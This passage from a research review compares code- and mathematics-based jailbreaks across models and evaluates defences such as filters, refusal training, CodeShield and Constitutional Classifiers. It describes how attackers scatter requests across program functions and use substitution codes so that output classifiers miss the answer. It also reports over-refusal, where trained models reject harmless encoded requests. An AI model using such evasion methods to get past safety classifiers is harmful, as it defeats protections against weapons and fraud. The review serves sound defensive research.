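The result for GPT-4o is within two points of Liu and colleagues' figure, which is unusually close for this field. This suggests that the lower rates on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are due more to changes in the models than to a fault in the repeat test. With the same requests and judge, the rate fell by about two-thirds from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.6. Nobody can now check the Claude 3.7 Sonnet figure, because the model has been unavailable through Anthropic's API since May 10, 2026.

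The lowest success rate was on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where about 158 of the 520 requests still led to a harmful answer. FlipAttack, which reverses the text of a request, never succeeded on that model or on GPT-5.

Wu and colleagues report higher jailbreak success rates on GPT-5.2 (69.3%) and Sonnet 4.6 (30.4%) than Hoang and colleagues do on GPT-5 (43.8%) and Sonnet 4.5 (12.3%), but this doesn't show that the newer models are less safe. The two studies used different requests and judges. Hoang and colleagues also let the reasoning models think briefly before answering, whereas Wu and colleagues turned reasoning off for GPT-5.2. That may have raised its rate, since Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

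Wu and colleagues averaged results over three of CodeChameleon's four reorderings, leaving out the one based on word length. The spread around the average was only 1.7 points on GPT-5.2, but 12.8 on Gemini 3 Pro and 16.7 on Grok 4.1. On those last two models, an attacker who knew the best reordering would probably do better than the average in the table.

CodeChameleon may outperform CodeAttack because it bans refusal words or because it scrambles the request, which CodeAttack's string version leaves readable. CodeChameleon also supplies a finished decoding function, but this should matter less for strong models. Running CodeAttack's stack version on the same four models would show how much of the gap comes from scrambling.

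### MathPrompt

Zhang and colleagues repeated MathPrompt on several models, including the newer GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 Nano judged the answers. The table compares these newer models with older ones from the same experiment.

| Model | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, set theory | JailbreakBench, plain | JailbreakBench, set theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 60.4% | 10% | 70% |
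| GPT-5 Mini | 6.9% | 24.5% | 6% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5% | 27.7% | 5% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.4% | 65.4% | 4% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 67.3% | 11% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 56.6% | 6% | 64% |

Bethany and colleagues had reported a success rate of 77.5% for GPT-4o mini. Rates in the repeat test were somewhat lower on the same model, but still high. The method therefore also works when other researchers use it, and when GPT-4.1 Mini writes the problems instead of GPT-4o.

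OpenAI's newer models resisted the attack much better than GPT-4o-mini did. Google's showed no consistent improvement, since Gemini 3 Flash did slightly worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on one test set and better on the other. Gemini 3 Flash also answered more of the undisguised harmful requests than Gemini 2.0 Flash did, so its safeguards may be weaker in general.

The size of OpenAI's improvement depends heavily on the test set. GPT-5's rate was 24 points higher on JailbreakBench than on HarmBench, while Gemini 3 Flash's rate differed by less than two points. One possible reason is that OpenAI blocks certain requests about biology and weapons before they reach GPT-5, which would matter more on a test set with many such requests. This can't fully explain the gap, because set-theory prompts succeeded more often on JailbreakBench against all eight models in the experiment.

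Zhang and colleagues say that their formal logic encoding works better than set theory on newer, more robust models. Formal logic succeeded 42.1% of the time, averaged over GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, compared with 37.1% for set theory. The advantage comes entirely from GPT-5 Mini. On GPT-5, formal logic was about four points ahead on HarmBench and four behind on JailbreakBench, so there is no good evidence that either encoding works better on that model.

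### General tests of the newest models

Broader tests, which cover many kinds of jailbreak, have included more recent models. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues built attacks from 67 techniques, including code-completion formats and text encodings such as Base64. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by an expert. The 360 test requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

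A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also had none. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These differences between companies are too large to be measurement error.

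Some combinations may have worked on most requests despite the zeros. In a check against human labels, the automated judges missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If those error rates applied evenly, a combination would need to succeed about 98% of the time to score above the 75% threshold. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that revise their prompts in response to the model's answers.

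CodeChameleon succeeded 69.3% of the time on GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks. The models are different, and Timm and colleagues ran theirs with reasoning on, but the difference in requests probably matters more. Companies have put the most work into safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks, while JailbreakBench also includes fraud, disinformation and privacy. A model could block every disguised request about nerve agents and still answer a disguised request for a phishing email. The totals also don't show how the code-completion formats did on their own.

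The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested a broader range of harm, with 7,826 requests in ten categories, and found that fixed disguises now rarely work on Anthropic's recent models. In nearly 47,000 attempts on each model, the judges confirmed 80 successes on Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). The disguises included Base64, character ciphers and splitting a request into pieces, but no unfinished programs or mathematical problems. On earlier models, CodeChameleon remained effective longer than FlipAttack and the older ciphers, so the result may not apply to code or mathematics wrappers.

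Attacks that adapt to the model succeeded more often. A method that grows a tree of possible prompts and drops the weak branches succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against the newer Fable 5.1. One-shot persuasion worked on 0.4% of requests against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1. The institute used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which could account for some of the increase.

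CodeAttack and CodeChameleon use fixed templates, so their low success rates on some newer models are weak evidence of what an attacker could do by revising the program after each refusal. CodeMimicry already works that way, and repeating it on Anthropic's latest models would be a much harder test of their safeguards than rerunning the 2024 prompts.

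## Defences and what they stop

Developers can defend against disguised requests by changing or filtering the input, training the model to refuse more reliably, or checking its output. All of these defences can delay answers or block legitimate code and mathematics. Most experiments count only the attacks that get through, so less is known about these drawbacks than about how well the defences stop attacks.

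### Editing and filtering the input

Some early defences targeted jailbreaks that add a string of odd characters to a request. These strings are found by computer search, and changing a few characters usually stops them from working. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, therefore makes random changes to the prompt and compares the responses. Another defence has a language model paraphrase the prompt.

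Both methods can disrupt an attack that depends on exact wording, without having to recognize harm. A program that hides the lentil soup request doesn't depend on exact wording, because a model can read past a few wrong letters and a good paraphrase preserves the request's meaning. Ren and colleagues tested both methods against CodeAttack with the request stored in a stack. They also tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which checks whether a response is harmful.

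| Defence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (November) | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | CodeLlama-70b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 86% | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| Random insertion | 82% | 34% | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Random swap | 82% | 52% | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| Random patch | 82% | 40% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 84% | 84% | 80% | 74% |
| OpenAI moderation | 82% | 86% | 82% | 84% | 78% |

SmoothLLM's random edits lowered the success rate by at most four percentage points on every model except GPT-4. The larger drop on GPT-4 probably has little to do with the edits, because SmoothLLM also checks whether a response is safe by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal", and Ren and colleagues found that GPT-4 tends to include these in its harmful answers. Running the phrase search without the edits would have shown how much the edits added. A filter that blocks the word "illegal" would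 also stop many harmless answers about the law.

Random edits to prompts are especially disruptive for programmers and mathematicians. A changed character can add a bug to the program a user wants fixed, or turn a plus sign into a minus. Ren and colleagues did not measure this effect.

Joo and colleagues tested four defences against CodeChameleon on six models. These included a perplexity filter, which blocks prompts containing very improbable text; Llama Guard, a Meta model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe; and a system message with a reminder to give harmless answers.

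| Defence | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 56.0% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 86.9% | 51.0% | 55.8% | 68.2% |
| Llama Guard | 74.8% | 46.5% | 51.7% | 59.8% |
| Reminder | 96.0% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 52.3% |
| Paraphrase | 81.0% | 0.0% | 18.7% | 52.0% |

Paraphrasing stopped the attack completely on Claude 3.5 but had little effect on GPT-4o. The paraphrase probably left the hidden request recoverable, since GPT-4o could still answer it, but removed something that had kept Claude 3.5 from refusing.

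Llama Guard has to find the harmful request inside the code or mathematics that disguises it. It did this fairly well with LogiBreak, whose formulas keep most of the request's original words. Peng and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 classified about 36% of LogiBreak's prompts as safe. They present this as evidence that the attack is resilient, but the filter cut its average success rate on five models from 63% to 25%, with GPT-4 as the judge.

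Llama Guard lowered CodeChameleon's average by only 15 points. Joo and colleagues suggest that it caught some of these prompts because requests written as blocks of code look unusual. If so, it might also block ordinary code, but neither team tested the filter on harmless programs or formulas.

### Reminders and refusal training

A reminder adds only a few sentences to the prompt, but the model still has to recognize the harmful request. The table shows LogiBreak's success rate within five attempts, with and without a reminder, under two of the judges that Peng and colleagues used.

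| Model | GPT-4 judge | Refusal-phrase rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48% → 6% | 82% → 17% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% → 44% | 78% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% → 25% | 88% → 90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% → 27% | 82% → 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63% → 26% | 82% → 74% |

Only Llama began to refuse often. With most of the other models, the reminder evidently led to harmless or vague answers without a refusal phrase, which is still a useful result.

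The wording of the reminder could matter a good deal. The reminder Joo and colleagues used asks for detailed and comprehensive answers and mentions harm only in the word "non-harmful", which may be part of the reason it did nothing to protect GPT-4o from CodeChameleon.

A model trained to refuse encoded harmful requests can learn to refuse the encoding instead of the harm. Joo and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse a version of their own attack that wrote sensitive words as numbers. After one pass through the training examples, that version's success rate fell from 75.8% to 13.4%. The attack still worked 39% to 56% of the time with three encodings that were not in the training examples.

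After a second training pass, every version of the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, but the model accepted only 1.7% of harmless requests, down from 93.4% before training. Joo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but their experiment doesn't establish that, because they describe training only on attacks paired with refusals, without harmless lookalikes such as those in WildJailbreak.

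Released models can have the same problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. They then replaced the letters with lookalike characters, put the text in a typical attack template, and sent it again. The table shows the share of requests each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
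|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused every request in this encoding, harmful or not, although it could read the characters. An ordinary attack test would therefore rank it as the safest of the four models on these requests. With a different encoding, the mathematical bold alphabet, it refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, so the refusal of harmless requests depends on the encoding as well as the model.

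The template alone can cause refusals. Even with unaltered text in it, two of the four models had most of their trouble telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Further safety and skills training reduced the problem but did not fix it. Over a full published training sequence, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless encoded requests grew from 20 to 46 percentage points, while the gap for plain requests grew from 55 to 80.

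These results concern altered characters, which few people use for honest work. Refusing every prompt that contains them might be acceptable, but refusing every unfinished program or set theory problem would not be. Nobody appears to have published a similar test with ordinary code and mathematics inside the wrappers.

### Teaching a model to be safe in code

Refusal examples usually end in an English sentence, but some developer tools force a model's output to be valid code, which prevents the model from writing that sentence. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) propose a defence for this case, called CodeShield, in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*.

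CodeShield trains a model to prefer a refusal in words over harmless code, and harmless code over harmful code. When the model cannot refuse, it should write an unrelated, harmless program. The training data contains 2,000 harmful coding requests, each paired with a refusal, a harmful program and five randomly chosen harmless programs, so that the model does not depend on one stock response. It also includes 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve the model's skills.

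The table compares CodeShield with similar training that used only refusals as the preferred answers. The figures are average rates of harmful responses on two sets of malicious coding requests.

| Model and permitted output | Original model | Refusal training | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, words or code | 28.4% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, code only | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% |
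| Qwen2.5 7B, words or code | 71.9% | 34.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code only | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, words or code | 54.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, code only | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% |

Ordinary refusal training on Qwen2.5-Coder worked well only when the model could use words, and had little effect otherwise. This is some of the best evidence that safety learned in English transfers poorly to code, and it also shows that more suitable training examples can largely fix the problem.

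The effect on coding ability varied by model. On two standard tests, the average share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 68.6% to 66.9% on Qwen2.5-Coder, rose from 49.3% to 51.5% on Qwen2.5, and fell from 53.7% to 46.9% on Llama. Zhang, Lu and Li call the loss acceptable, but Llama's drop of nearly seven points is large for a coding assistant. Llama's score fell even further with refusal training alone, so safe code is probably not the cause.

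If a model trained with CodeShield misclassified a harmless request in code-only mode, the programmer would get a working but irrelevant program with no explanation. The harmful requests in the experiment were in plain words, so the results don't show whether the model would recognize one hidden in a stack or a formula.

### Reasoning about the rules before answering

A model that reasons before it answers can decode a request and then reconsider it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training models on the text of safety rules and on how to apply them. In one example, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI*, a model decoded an encrypted request for help with illegal activity, identified the rules that helping would break, and declined.

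*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) found that a Claude model exactly decoded 71% of harmless texts in four easy ciphers, but only 46% of harmful instructions. For GPT-4o the difference was six percentage points. The paper argues that a model should identify the harm in the underlying task and respond with discretion. This is better than refusing to decode, because the model could still help someone who is studying ciphers.

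*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* found that direct refusal training makes models rely on superficial shortcuts, and that training them to reason about safety for each query improved their resistance to unfamiliar attacks. This training may also work against requests disguised as code or mathematics, because the model has a chance to judge the request after decoding it, when it looks much more like the examples in its safety training.

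Longer reasoning may affect a model's decision to refuse less than it appears to. According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), a model's activations at the start of its reasoning already strongly indicate whether it will refuse, and later reasoning often has little influence. This would be a serious limitation when a request is disguised as code or mathematics, because the model may not yet have decoded the request when it starts reasoning. Tracking these activations as a model works through a CodeAttack prompt would show whether decoding the request can change the decision.

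Reasoning also helps the attacker when decoding is the main obstacle, as it did against Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two or more ciphers. Reasoning takes time as well. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) notes that putting a full safety policy in every prompt can cause long delays, which is one reason to teach the rules in training instead. The paper also traces some unsafe behaviour that survives this training to the base model.

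OpenAI has since changed its safety training to focus on whether the output is safe, not on how harmful the user's intent appears (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025). This should help against wrappers, which disguise the intent but still depend on getting a harmful answer. However, the reported safety gains are for questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, so the benefit against wrappers is an inference.

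### Checking the answer

There is a strong argument for checking outputs. An attacker can disguise a request in many ways, but the answer must be readable to be useful, so a filter that checks the answer shouldn't need to decode anything. For example, a lentil soup recipe still mentions lentils and simmering, whether the request was written as a binary tree or a theorem.

In 2024, OpenAI's moderation endpoint lowered CodeAttack's success rate by only zero to eight percentage points. This may be partly because a filter built to detect hate speech or violence could pass instructions for fraud. Ren and colleagues also had models grade their own responses, and both Claude models rated fewer of them harmful when they were in code. Claude-2 rated 68% harmful as code and 84% after the text was extracted, and for Claude-1 the figures were 26% and 58%.

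Some of these models missed the harmful text in the program. Others detected it but produced the argument that a program didn't directly fulfil the user's request. CodeLlama-70b made the opposite mistake and rated 98% of the programs harmful, apparently because they contained sensitive words. Such a filter would be useless to programmers. Extracting a program's comments and stored text before checking them takes little computation and would probably help.

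Anthropic built a much stronger system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). One model checks inputs and another checks outputs. To train them, the researchers wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, had language models generate examples of both, and varied the examples through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. The output classifier scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

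With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95% of new jailbreak attempts aimed at chemical weapons, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A different, earlier version withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by outside testers, but it refused far more harmless requests.

Later attacks exposed a weakness in checking inputs and outputs separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got a request past the input classifier by scattering it across functions in a larger program. They also had the model disguise its answer. In the soup example, the user could tell the model to call lentils "gravel" and stock "cement", so that the recipe would read like building instructions. The attacker can read the answer because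 they know the substitutions, but a classifier that sees only the output can't.

Checking outputs works only if someone who has seen the whole exchange can understand the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate checks with a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Reading them together often makes scattered requests recognizable, because the model reassembles them as it replies. This fits the finding by Chua and colleagues that a harm signal for CodeAttack appears only during the reply.

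Disguising the answer also makes it less accurate. Two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

Running a large classifier on the whole exchange takes a lot of compute, so the final system uses two stages. The first stage is a probe that checks activations the model already computes. Only exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic, go to a separate classifier. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

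| System | Computing cost relative to the old classifiers | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

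The savings in computation are clear, but the gains in security are less certain. At the old system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four serious vulnerabilities, so finding two could easily be luck. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This is stronger evidence of improvement, although the test questions, rewards and protected models also changed.

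A refusal rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000, but the refusals won't be spread evenly across users. Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemist who writes software could be refused much more often than average, though Cunningham and colleagues give no separate rate for code or mathematics.

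All of these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and extending the rules to other kinds of harm would probably cause more mistaken refusals. Even within biology, Zhu and colleagues found that Anthropic's deployed classifiers blocked most but not all encoded attacks.

Probes can fail on unfamiliar inputs, but they may keep working when a model stops refusing. Cao and colleagues found that plain harmful requests remained easy to detect in the activations of models that answered most of them. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found the same in models trained on 300 harmful examples.

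### What completion tools can afford

Inline completion tools have little time for extra checks, but safety training adds no delay during use. Zhang, Lu and Li chose safety training for this reason, and because a filter offers no protection once users run a model on their own computers.

Probes also seem to need little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The company running the model could use a probe to check every suggestion with almost no delay. Sharma and colleagues designed their token-by-token output check with coding assistants in mind, but running a separate classifier on every suggestion would take longer.

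Unlike a chatbot, a completion tool can simply show nothing. Programmers already ignore many suggestions, so wrongly withholding one does little harm, and the tool could drop a suspicious suggestion without waiting for a second check. But each suggestion may be only a few lines long, so an attacker could accept a harmful answer piece by piece. The check would therefore have to cover the surrounding file as well as the new text. No published test shows how well this would work on Copilot or its rivals, or how much ordinary code it would block.
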